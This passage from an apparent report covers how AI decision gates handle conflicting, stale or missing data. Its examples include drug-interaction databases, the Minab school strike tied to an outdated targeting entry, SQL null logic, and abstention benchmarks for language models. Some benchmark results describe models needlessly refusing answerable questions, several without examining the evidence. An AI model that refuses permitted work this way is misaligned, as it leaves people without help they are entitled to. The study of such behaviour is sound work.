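| Carbamazepine and rivaroxaban | Major, avoid | Major, avoid | Major, avoid |

Researchers often measure such agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

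Shareef and colleagues found a kappa of 0.16 for severity among the 107 pairs in all three databases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The newest figures, published by Xu, Song and colleagues in October 2026, are lower still. The researchers checked 3,476 outpatient prescriptions from a Beijing hospital, each including a common type of antidepressant, against Micromedex and Lexi-Interact, Lexicomp's interaction tool. Severity ratings matched for 5 of 32 drug pairs that both databases listed. Kappa was 0.034, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 4 matches.

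In all 27 mismatches, Micromedex had the more severe rating. Of the 939 interactions it detected in the prescriptions, 932 were rated "major" or worse, compared with 130 of the 1,335 that Lexi-Interact detected. A hard gate that blocked everything rated "major" or worse would therefore stop 99% of the detected interactions with Micromedex and 10% with Lexi-Interact, so the hospital's choice of database would matter more than the wording of its rule.

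For those 32 pairs, always using the stricter rating would amount to using Micromedex alone. But Micromedex is not stricter for every combination. Lexi-Interact gave a moderate warning in 207 cases where a patient took one of the antidepressants with a drug that lowers blood sugar, and Micromedex had no entry for these combinations.

None of this shows how often the databases are wrong. The two 2026 prescription studies compared databases with each other, not with harm to patients, and the researchers had to convert different rating systems to common scales. An editor may have left out an interaction deliberately because the evidence was weak, but a gate that treats every omission as "safe" does not distinguish that decision from an oversight.

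Shareef and colleagues advise prescribers to consult several references. An automatic gate that does the same fills some gaps but produces more conflicts and warnings. A hospital could ask its pharmacists to settle the conflicts for the drugs it uses most, and store each decision with its reason and a review date. For the remaining conflicts, the gate could show the physician both ratings and their sources, because averaging "avoid" and "no action" into "monitor" would produce advice that neither database gives.

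### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Several reports trace the strike to an outdated entry in a military database, but they differ on how much the people and the software each contributed. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

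The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the main US targeting database still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images showed that walls had separated the school from the military area by around 2017. Officials told Bloomberg that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 in a system separate from the targeting database. If so, the knowledge base was out of date and conflicted with another record, and a lookup in the main database could not reveal either problem.

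The military may nevertheless have had a warning. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about information that needed to be verified again. Three people familiar with the matter told CNN that commanders set these alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

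If CNN's sources are right, the currency check worked, but it only produced a warning, and the people approving the strike could proceed anyway. The warning also may not have made the school stand out much, because much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was reportedly more than ten years old and many other entries probably needed the same alert. A hard gate would have held every such target until someone verified it again, causing the delay that the commanders reportedly wanted to avoid.

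The role of AI is more contested. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as a decision-support program that the Pentagon used to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the school strike.

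Palantir later added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg and relayed by Zee News. The addition does not show that Maven had malfunctioned. It is consistent with both Palantir's denial and the officials' account, since staff may have relied on a check that did not yet exist.

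Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who analysed the images and compiled the target lists. The article appeared in March, before the reports by CNN and Bloomberg, and its sources included former military officials. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. He also says that human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared old and new satellite images, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that information. Human approval adds little protection against a stale entry if the approver relies on the same entry.

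Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reported use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, regardless of which tools the military used. By mid-October the Pentagon had not given its own account. In mid-July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review that would help determine what happened. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not publish its findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

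## What should a gate do when data are missing?

An outdated entry still has a value and perhaps a date, so a gate can test it. In the antibiotic assistant's case, the kidney-function field has no value, but the gate must still produce a result. The right response depends partly on why the field is empty, which can't be determined from the null itself.

### Why a field is empty

| Situation | In the hospital | What would help |
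|---|---|---|
| Not measured | Nobody ordered the kidney test | Order it |
| Not applicable | The patient is on dialysis, so the usual kidney estimate means little | Use the dosing rule for dialysis |
| Lost | The laboratory ran the test, but the result never reached the record | Call the laboratory |
| Stale | The only result is two years old | Repeat the test |
| Truly zero | A nurse measured the patient's urine output and found none | Treat it as an urgent finding |

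Many databases store the same null whether nobody ordered the test, the test doesn't apply, or the result got lost. A second field for the reason would distinguish these cases. A stale result passes any check that only tests for null.

Software can also confuse a zero with a blank. If an import program writes 0 into empty fields, a patient whose urine output nobody measured appears to have failing kidneys. The opposite mistake is easy to make in Python and JavaScript, where a careless check for missing values treats 0 as missing.

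HOMEPOT checks for blanks and for age separately. The age limit is 300 seconds, but there is no documented minimum for completeness. Each check records the field, the observed value and the threshold, so a technician can tell whether a reading was blank or old, although both failures lead to the same limited-trust mode. Ghorbani et al. (2026) also name freshness, along with quality and structure, as a limit on how dependable language-model assistants for device fleets can be.

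### How the wording of a rule changes the outcome

Suppose the proposed drug is unsafe when kidney function is below 30 millilitres per minute. If the value is null, SQL, the standard language for querying databases, treats the statement "kidney function is below 30" as neither true nor false but "unknown", a third truth value. The negation of unknown is also unknown. The table shows how SQL combines two statements, p and q, in either order.

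| p | q | p AND q | p OR q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

The result is definite whenever the known statement settles it. For example, "false AND unknown" is false because it would be false whether the unknown part is true or false.

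A programmer can write the kidney rule in at least three ways, and SQL does not treat unknown the same way in all of them.

| How the programmer writes the rule | What SQL does | The patient with the null |
|---|---|---|
| A filter keeps rows where `kidney_function >= 30` | Keeps a row only if the condition is true | Blocked |
| A rule rejects rows where `kidney_function < 30` | Rejects a row only if the condition is true | Passes |
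| The table has the constraint `CHECK (kidney_function >= 30)` | Refuses a row only if the condition is false | Passes |

The three versions give the same result for every patient with a recorded value, so a test set without empty fields would never show how they differ. The version that blocks the patient is also unsatisfactory, because the patient drops out of the results and the physician gets no explanation.

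Moving the rule to another programming language can change the outcome again. JavaScript converts null to 0 in this comparison, so "below 30" is true and the gate blocks the drug. Many data-analysis tools represent a missing number as NaN ("not a number"). For NaN, "below 30" is false, so "not below 30" is true and the drug passes, whereas in SQL "not below 30" would still be unknown.

The remedy is to test for null before comparing anything. The gate can then return "unsafe" for a value below 30, "allowed" for 30 or more, and "kidney function unknown" for a null.

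### When the missing value cannot change the answer

If a patient's kidney function value is null, SQL returns unknown for "kidney function is below 30 or at least 30", even though every possible number makes the statement true. SQL evaluates the two halves separately, without checking whether the whole statement holds for every value the field could have. A gate that makes this check can sometimes reach a safe conclusion from an incomplete record.

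Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, define this for medical scores that lead to a decision at some threshold T. Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals still possible given the known items. The missing items don't matter if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

and they do matter if S_min < T ≤ S_max. One of their examples is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with a common heart-rhythm disorder and counts 2 points or more as high risk. A patient aged 80 with high blood pressure already has 2 points, so it makes no difference that nobody recorded whether they have diabetes. If the patient had only the point for age, and the record didn't mention whether they had ever had a stroke (2 points), the total could be 1 or 3.

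The same reasoning works for the kidney rule if the hospital estimates kidney function with the Cockcroft-Gault formula. For men it is

kidney function = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

with weight in kilograms and creatinine, a waste product in the blood, in milligrams per decilitre. Take a man of 80 with a creatinine of 4.0 and no recorded weight. The formula gives 0.208 times his weight, which is below 30 unless he weighs at least 144 kg. The gate can block the drug without knowing his exact weight. With a creatinine of 1.5, the result would be 28 at 50 kg and 39 at 70 kg, so the gate would need the weight.

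### What each response costs

If the missing value could change the decision, the system can abstain, ask for the value, estimate it, or give weaker advice. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) measured some of the drawbacks of these options using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six medical calculators, including Cockcroft-Gault with a cutoff of 30.

In Vera Zúñiga's design, a language model reads the patient's notes and marks each fact as present, absent or unknown, quoting the words that support it. Ordinary code discards any claim whose quotation isn't in the notes. The code then works out which risk categories are still possible and asks a simulated clinician only about facts that could change the category. The table compares this policy with three others. Its last column shows the results when the clinician sometimes had no answer or gave a wrong one.

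| Policy | Correct category | Questions per case | Patients placed in too low a risk category | Correct category, unreliable clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for every missing value | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Ask only if the answer could matter | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Treat missing values as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% | 88.0% |
| Let Claude Opus 5.5 handle the whole case | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% | 83.5% |

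With an unreliable clinician, treating missing values as normal placed 8.4% of patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.3% for the policy that asked only when the answer mattered. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would still choose the more dangerous policy, because that measure counts every abstention as an error, and a policy that treats missing values as normal rarely asks and so seldom has to abstain.

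The notes were cleaner than real ones, and one physician reviewed the rules, so the differences between policies are more informative than the accuracy figures. Opus 5.5 did very well with a reliable clinician. With an unreliable one, it answered before it had enough facts to determine the category in 2.7% of cases, while the two policies that asked questions but let code make the decision never did.

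**Abstaining** avoids a guess but gives the physician no help. Vera Zúñiga examined 584 real case reports and found that only 52% contained enough information to settle the category, so a system that abstained in all the other cases would give no recommendation about half the time. For a score used with chest pain, the share with enough information was 13%. Watanabe and colleagues point out that needless abstention can harm patients by causing delays and unnecessary tests.

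An abstention is more useful if it comes with a reason. Gárate and colleagues define five categories of reasons. The examples are invented.

| Category | Example for the antibiotic assistant |
|---|---|
| Missing inputs | The kidney field is empty |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | The patient takes an experimental drug that no rule covers |
| Conflicting signals | One entry triggers the rule for a penicillin allergy, and another triggers a rule that calls for penicillin |
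| Explicit exclusions | The patient is a newborn, and the system covers only adults |
| Conservative ambiguity | Every rule permits the drug, but doubt remains about where the infection started |

"Missing inputs" covers both a test that nobody ordered and a result that was lost, so the physician would need a more specific message to know whom to call. "Conservative ambiguity" is the hardest category to build because a program with fixed rules can use it only if someone has specified in advance which kinds of doubt qualify.

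**Asking** takes the physician's time, and the answer may not be available yet. In Vera Zúñiga's simulation, one important blood test was unavailable in 10% of cases. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) separate asking for information from handing the case to a clinician, two actions that a simple choice between answering and abstaining would merge. They gave three language models the same 200 incomplete cases, and the models chose different actions in 137 of them. For one model, Qwen, they also compared the information it requested with randomly chosen information. Which information was used more clearly affected whether Qwen then made a decision than whether its diagnosis was right. Adding the option to ask prevented some wrong decisions but also some correct ones.

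**Estimating** keeps the process moving, but it can hide the risk that the gate exists to catch. Suppose kidney function among similar patients averages 75, with a standard deviation of 25 and a roughly normal distribution. About 3.6% of them are then below 30. If the software writes 75 into the empty field, the patient passes and the 3.6% disappears from view. Keeping the probability allows a better comparison. If p is the chance that the value is below 30, H the harm of giving the drug to such a patient, and D the harm of waiting for the test, giving the drug now makes sense only if

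p × H < D

With p at 3.6%, the drug is worth giving only if the harm to a patient with weak kidneys is less than about 28 times the harm of waiting. The software should also label the 75 as an estimate, or another program might later read it as a laboratory result.

Assuming the worst value instead of the average is only sometimes safer. Vera Zúñiga recommends assigning the highest risk category still possible when nobody can supply the missing information. With the unreliable clinician, this placed roughly 10 to 13% of patients in too high a category, which mostly results in extra care. But for the antibiotic, assuming very weak kidneys would lead to a smaller dose, which might not cure the infection.

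**Downgrading** keeps the part of the advice that doesn't depend on the missing value. The assistant could name the class of antibiotic and leave the dose open, or it could propose a drug that the kidneys don't clear. The alternative drug may work less well or act on more kinds of bacteria than necessary. If the dose is left open, a hurried physician may fill in the usual one from memory. For a patient who is getting worse, it may be best to order the kidney test at once and propose a drug that is safe at any kidney function, if there is one.

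### When a missing test is informative

Physicians tend to order tests when they suspect a problem, so the absence of a test can itself be evidence. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and its physicians test the kidneys of the 600 they worry about. Of these, 120 (20%) have kidney function below 30. Among the 400 untested patients, 8 (2%) do. Software that applied the tested patients' 20% rate to the untested patients would overstate their risk tenfold.

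Software that learns to treat a blank as a good sign works only as long as the physicians' testing habits stay the same. If the laboratory's equipment breaks down over a weekend, results will be missing even for the patients the physicians are most worried about, and the software will still treat those blanks as a good sign. An assistant that often recommends the kidney test would also change which patients go untested.

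Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the recorded information. Nobody can tell this from the recorded values alone, because checking requires the missing ones. The hospital could find out by testing a random sample of the patients whom its physicians would have left untested.

When a machine stops sending data, that may be the fault someone is trying to diagnose. When a technician asks HOMEPOT why a till keeps going offline, the till may have sent no readings for an hour. Gate B then fails and the software marks the answer as limited-trust, although the gap in the readings is the best evidence available. Limiting trust makes sense for a claim about the till's processor or memory, since those readings are old, but it makes less sense for the claim that the till is offline. A gate that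 checked each claim separately could treat the missing readings as evidence that the till is offline and still limit trust in claims about its processor or memory.

### Leaving no way to guess

The designs described so far detect a gap and then choose a response. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a way to make some guesses impossible. It draws on a system Wu led at Apple, which answered sales staff's questions about products and shops for about two years. The paper's main rule is that a component that can invent things may influence which question the system answers, but never which value the system returns.

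A user might type only "sales". The outer part of the system, which may use a language model, identifies what the user has specified, leaves the rest blank, and asks for the missing product, place or date. The inner part, which contains no language model, compares the completed request with a few thousand prewritten question templates. If one fits, the system restates the question in plain words, and the user confirms it before fixed code turns it into a database query. If none fits, the system declines and suggests similar questions it can answer.

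Wu calls this structural abstention. In statistical abstention, a system produces an answer, estimates how likely it is to be right, and withholds it if the estimate is too low. That works only if the estimate is reliable. Structural abstention needs no estimate, because a request that fits no template never becomes a query. The system could also detect questions that sound clear but have no single answer. Some shops belonged to two categories, so adding the categories' sales together would count those shops twice. The system asked the user to choose one.

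In the hospital, a language model could help work out what the physician needs, while a fixed table gave the dose for each combination of drug, infection and kidney result. If the kidney result were missing, the assistant would have no dose to display, but the language model could still phrase the request for the test.

This safeguard limits the questions the system can answer, because people have to write every template. An error in a template produces wrong answers without warning, and users may confirm a question without reading it properly. Wu also notes that the approach would only hinder an analyst who explores new questions and can check the queries. The paper gives no accuracy figures, and Wu knows of no study that tests its central claim, that visible refusals serve users better than fluent mistakes. Towards the end of the project, the team was moving to a language model that wrote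 the queries itself, although the database still did the arithmetic.

Although the design protects against gaps in the question, it doesn't catch missing values in the stored data. Suppose three shops should have reported their sales, and the database contains 10, 20 and a null. SQL's sum and average functions skip nulls, so the total is 30 and the average is 15. If the third shop made sales but didn't report them, the total is too low, even though the user confirmed the right question and no model invented anything. The inner part needs its own check for nulls.

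*Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026) extends explicit gaps to document searches. After a search, a language model must either approve a document as relevant or record a "knowledge gap", which the final answer must mention. The demonstration used six invented documents about two colleges, with the graduate employment rate missing for one of them. An ordinary search system using the same model, GPT-5.2, also did not make up the missing rate, so the demonstration shows better record-keeping rather than fewer errors. The design records a gap after a single failed search, so Chethan's factory assistant, which found its station on the second attempt, would have stopped searching too early.

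### Whether language models abstain when they should

Some systems rely on the language model to detect that a fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a collection that includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A typical question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, fell to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step lowered abstention by 24% on average.

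Those models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained on only 38% of medical questions when the necessary information was removed, but this result can't be used to judge current systems. The newest results are much better on some tests and still poor on others.

The most encouraging results come from *EarthRecord* (November 2026), in which models use tools to answer questions about changes in satellite images. Each model had 36 runs on questions with insufficient evidence and 219 on recognition questions, which are about what the images show. Recognition questions have answers, so abstaining on them was a mistake.

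| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 runs | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0.0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol abstained almost every time they should have and rarely otherwise. The 36 runs cover only 12 different questions, so these near-perfect scores are less certain than they look. Astra and Terra also declined many recognition questions, mostly without looking at an image. Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

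Models do worse when a multiple-choice question omits the correct option but keeps plausible wrong ones. In the legal test *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong option in 38% of such cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) found that removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. Even with the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models. A high abstention rate in that test therefore mostly reflected a model's general caution and was weak evidence that it had noticed the missing answer.

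Even these tests may be easier than work on a hospital ward. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) includes a "not enough information" option and, in cases where something is missing, tells the model that the option exists, which is a hint that a real patient record doesn't contain.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on paired versions of each task, one complete and one containing a reason to stop. A model gets credit only if it acts on the first and abstains on the second, so a model that always refuses scores zero. When the reason to stop was a missing parameter, the best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 69% of the pairs right. The tests predate the GPT-6 models.

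Telling a model to be careful only partly helps. Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on medical scores with missing items, using only scores that each model could explain correctly. A prompt that encouraged caution raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 64% to 86% when the missing items mattered, but lowered it from 81% to 62% when they didn't. Across the models, 102 of the 125 classified errors came from assuming a plausible value for a missing item. The physician with the empty kidney field risks the same mistake, but a model's assumption may be buried in a long explanation.

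*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models could recognise a question as incomplete and still give a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that at most about the first quarter of the written reasoning was enough to identify the missing information. These findings favour designs like Vera Zúñiga's, in which the model only reports what is unknown and code decides whether to continue. In that design, a small model running on a laptop was enough for the reading step, and 99.8% of cases ended in the correct category.

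A model may be less likely to abstain when it has a fuller patient record. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's record didn't contain. The models abstained in 88 to 99% of cases when given only the last visit, but in 70 to 91% when given the whole record, although the facts were still missing. An assistant that reads ten years of notes before proposing an antibiotic may therefore be more likely to supply a kidney result that nobody measured.

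## When are sparse data enough to support a recommendation?

Suppose the laboratory finds the missing kidney result, and it is normal. The assistant's proposal still rests on the records of 20 similar patients. Even if the drug worked for all of them, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a drug that fails in 10% of patients would still work for 20 in a row about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

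### What a clean record rules out

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive a 95% upper bound on the failure rate for small trials with no failures, and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. The bound is 13.9% after 20 cases without a failure and 4.9% after 60. A drug with a failure rate above 13.9% would get through 20 patients without a failure less than 5% of the time.

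The rule of three replaces the formula with 3/n, which gives 15% for 20 cases and 5% for 60. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of operations with no complications. They state the rule for more than 30 cases, and at 20 its estimate is slightly too high.

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate considerably, to 21.6% with 20 cases and 7.7% with 60.

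The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and that the next patient resembles them. If 15 of the 20 patients caught the same strain in one outbreak, their recoveries are little evidence of how well the drug works against other strains. The record may also overstate the drug's success if patients went to another hospital after the drug failed.

### Chow's rule

As with the missing kidney value, the system has to compare expected costs. If a wrong recommendation costs E and an abstention costs A, it should abstain when p × E is greater than A, or in other words when

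p > A / E

This is Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject uncertain cases. If the hospital decides that a failed drug is 10 times as bad as leaving the physician to choose without a recommendation, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If the assistant uses the upper bound as a cautious estimate of p, it abstains after 20 cases with no failures and recommends the drug after 60. The bound first drops below 10% at 29 cases with no failures, or at 46 cases with one failure.

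The losses from a wrong recommendation and a needless refusal must both be measured against a correct recommendation. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −L and a needless refusal as −C. A model should then answer if its chance of being right is at least (L − C) / (1 + L). With L = 10 and C = 1, a refusal scores 2 points below a correct answer and an error scores 11 points below, so the model may answer with up to an 18% (2/11) chance of error. Dividing C by L would give a limit of only 10%, because it leaves out the +1 for a correct answer.

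The loss from abstaining also depends on how well the physician can do alone. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves a related rule, under which an agent that can ask for help does so when help is likely enough to improve its output.

A bigger difficulty is that Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are very inaccurate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) notes that these probabilities can be hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, but that the decision requires knowing only which side of the threshold they fall on. An upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate is therefore enough to recommend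 the drug, even if the true rate could be anywhere below that.

### Using the upper bound is a design choice

Chow's rule minimises expected cost. For a single decision, this depends on the average of the plausible failure rates rather than the highest, so the rule does not require the hospital to use an upper bound.

Calculating that average requires a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the 20 cases. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the average after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2). The table applies the 10% threshold to both estimates.

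| Cases, all successful | 95% upper bound | Decision | Average with a uniform prior | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% | Abstain | 9.1% | Recommend |
| 20 | 13.9% | Abstain | 4.5% | Recommend |
| 29 | 9.8% | Recommend | 3.2% | Recommend |
| 60 | 4.9% | Recommend | 1.6% | Recommend |

The same 20 patients can therefore lead to either decision. The confidence level also affects the decision. If it is 80% instead of 95%, the upper bound for 20 clean cases is 7.7%, and the assistant recommends the drug.

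Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue against using the bound this way. One of the three had a newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that figure gives Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the average from a prior based on expert advice gives 5.3%. The bound is a cautious assumption about the test, but it cuts the estimated chance of illness to about a third, which makes a real illness easier to dismiss.

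The uniform prior gives even odds that an established antibiotic fails in more than half of patients, which is absurd. Winkler and colleagues also show that standard priors meant to express ignorance disagree when there are no failures. After 20 cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the drug's failure rate ranges from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on which of these priors the statistician picks.

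I think the bound is defensible for a hospital that has no reasonable prior, but it adds caution on top of the cost ratio. If the physicians set the cost of an error at 10 because they were already being careful, the hospital is counting the same concern twice. Openly raising the cost of an error instead would at least let the physicians debate the number.

### Coverage and error

A system that abstains more often usually makes fewer mistakes but also helps less often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports both coverage (the share of cases answered) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), because accuracy on the answered cases doesn't show how many cases the system declined.

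*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on school science questions. The small model Qwen3-4B got 12.6% wrong when it answered everything. With a single confidence threshold, it answered 85% of the questions and got 7.0% of those wrong. With stricter thresholds that depended on question difficulty, it answered 48% and got 1.8% of those wrong. The table converts these averages into approximate numbers per 1,000 questions and adds the total penalty, counting each abstention as 1.

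| Policy | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Cost if an error costs 10 | Cost if an error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 126 | 0 | 1,260 | 630 |
| Single threshold | 59 | 151 | 741 | 446 |
| Thresholds by difficulty | 9 | 522 | 612 | 567 |

Moving from the single threshold to the strictest policy prevents another 50 wrong answers but also withholds about 320 correct ones. The strictest policy has the lowest total penalty if each wrong answer is assigned a penalty of 10, and the single threshold has the lowest if that penalty is 5.

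A more capable model is not necessarily better at judging when to answer and when to decline. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and scored them using language-model judges' estimates of how serious each error would be. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, at 75%, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it declined only 62% of the unanswerable questions, while Gemini declined 92% and got the best overall score. The test did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

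### An example from job interviews

Too little evidence can also mean a short or vague answer from one person. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) compared four ways of assessing job interviews. Each could recommend advancing the candidate, recommend against it, or defer. The final test used 216 synthetic responses to questions in software engineering, customer support and operations.

The scoring-only method rated each response from 1 to 4 on three criteria and deferred when the average was neither high nor low. The evidence-aware method classified the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient, so that leaving something out did not count as incompetence. The traceability method also checked that supporting quotations appeared in the response. The integrated method added a stability gate, which compared three differently worded versions of the same answer and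 deferred all three unless they led to the same firm recommendation.

| Method | Coverage | Disagreement with the reference | Unsupported "advance" | Deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring-only | 71.3% | 1.95% (3 of 154) | 3 | 62 |
| Evidence-aware | 92.6% | 4.5% (9 of 200) | 6 | 16 |
| Traceability | 90.3% | 4.1% (8 of 195) | 5 | 21 |
| Integrated | 85.2% | 3.8% (7 of 184) | 4 | 32 |

An "advance" recommendation counts as unsupported if it differs from the reference answer. The reference answers were AI-assisted, and most came from the same model family that wrote the responses. No independent human experts determined the right answers, so a recommendation that differs from the reference is not necessarily wrong.

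If the references were right, the best method would again depend on how bad an error is compared with a deferral. Scoring-only would be best if an error were more than about eight times as bad, evidence-aware if it were less than five times as bad, and traceability in between. The integrated method, which has the most safeguards, would never be best. Its stability gate deferred 11 more responses than traceability alone, and 10 of those recommendations had agreed with the reference. All 10 came from groups in which two versions led to "advance" and the third to a deferral, so one deferral blocked two apparently good recommendations.

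The gate did better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 extra responses it deferred disagreed with the reference. The 216 responses also came from only 24 scenarios, with nine related responses each. Like the patients from one outbreak, they provide fewer independent cases than the total of 216, so a difference of one or two disagreements is weak evidence.

### Borrowing from similar cases

A hospital with 20 patients could also use data from a larger group, such as everyone who took the drug for a related infection. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, or partial pooling. A simple version weights the small group's result by n/(n + k), where n is the number of patients in the small group and k is a number the designer chooses, and gives the rest of the weight to the larger group. Suppose k is 50 and the drug failed in 8% of the larger group but in none of the 20 patients. The small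 group's result gets a weight of 20/70, or 29%, and the pooled failure rate is 5.7%, so the assistant now recommends the drug.

Borrowing evidence from similar cases can change a conclusion substantially. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. If the radiologists assume beforehand that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one, which caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, the bound falls to 0.11%.

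Most of that drop comes from the assumption that the two agents are alike. For a rare group, such an assumption has more influence on the estimate and is harder to test. Suppose the hospital has treated only three patients with an unusual immune disorder, all successfully, but the drug's true failure rate for such patients is 30%. Three successes would still happen 34% of the time. The three patients' results get only 3/53 of the weight in the pooled estimate, so it comes to 7.5%, and the assistant recommends a drug whose true failure rate for this group is three times the threshold.

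### Conformal prediction sets

A system can also give several possible answers when the evidence does not single one out. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes an image of colon tissue and returns two labels, normal tissue and a tissue type associated with cancer. A conformal prediction set is a list like this, built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

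An antibiotic assistant could use a conformal prediction set to list the bacteria that might be causing an infection. The hospital sets aside past cases in which the laboratory later identified the bacterium, and scores each case by how badly the model's prediction fitted the laboratory's result. It sorts these scores from best to worst and uses the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold, where n is the number of cases. With 20 cases, this is the 19th score. For a new patient, the set includes every bacterium whose score is no worse than the threshold. If one drug works against all of them, the assistant can recommend it without knowing which is responsible. Otherwise it can abstain or ask for a laboratory culture.

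The method works with any model, though a poor one produces long lists. It assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the past cases, roughly as if all of them had come from the same population in random order. A new resistant strain would break this assumption.

The 90% is also an average over many samples of past cases, whereas a hospital usually calibrates its system once. In an experiment by Kladny and colleagues, 19% of calibrations with 10 cases produced sets of answers that included the right one less than 85% of the time. None did with 200 cases. With 20 cases, the theoretical chance of such a shortfall is about 18%, so doubling the sample from 10 hardly reduces the risk.

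### Why rare groups remain a problem

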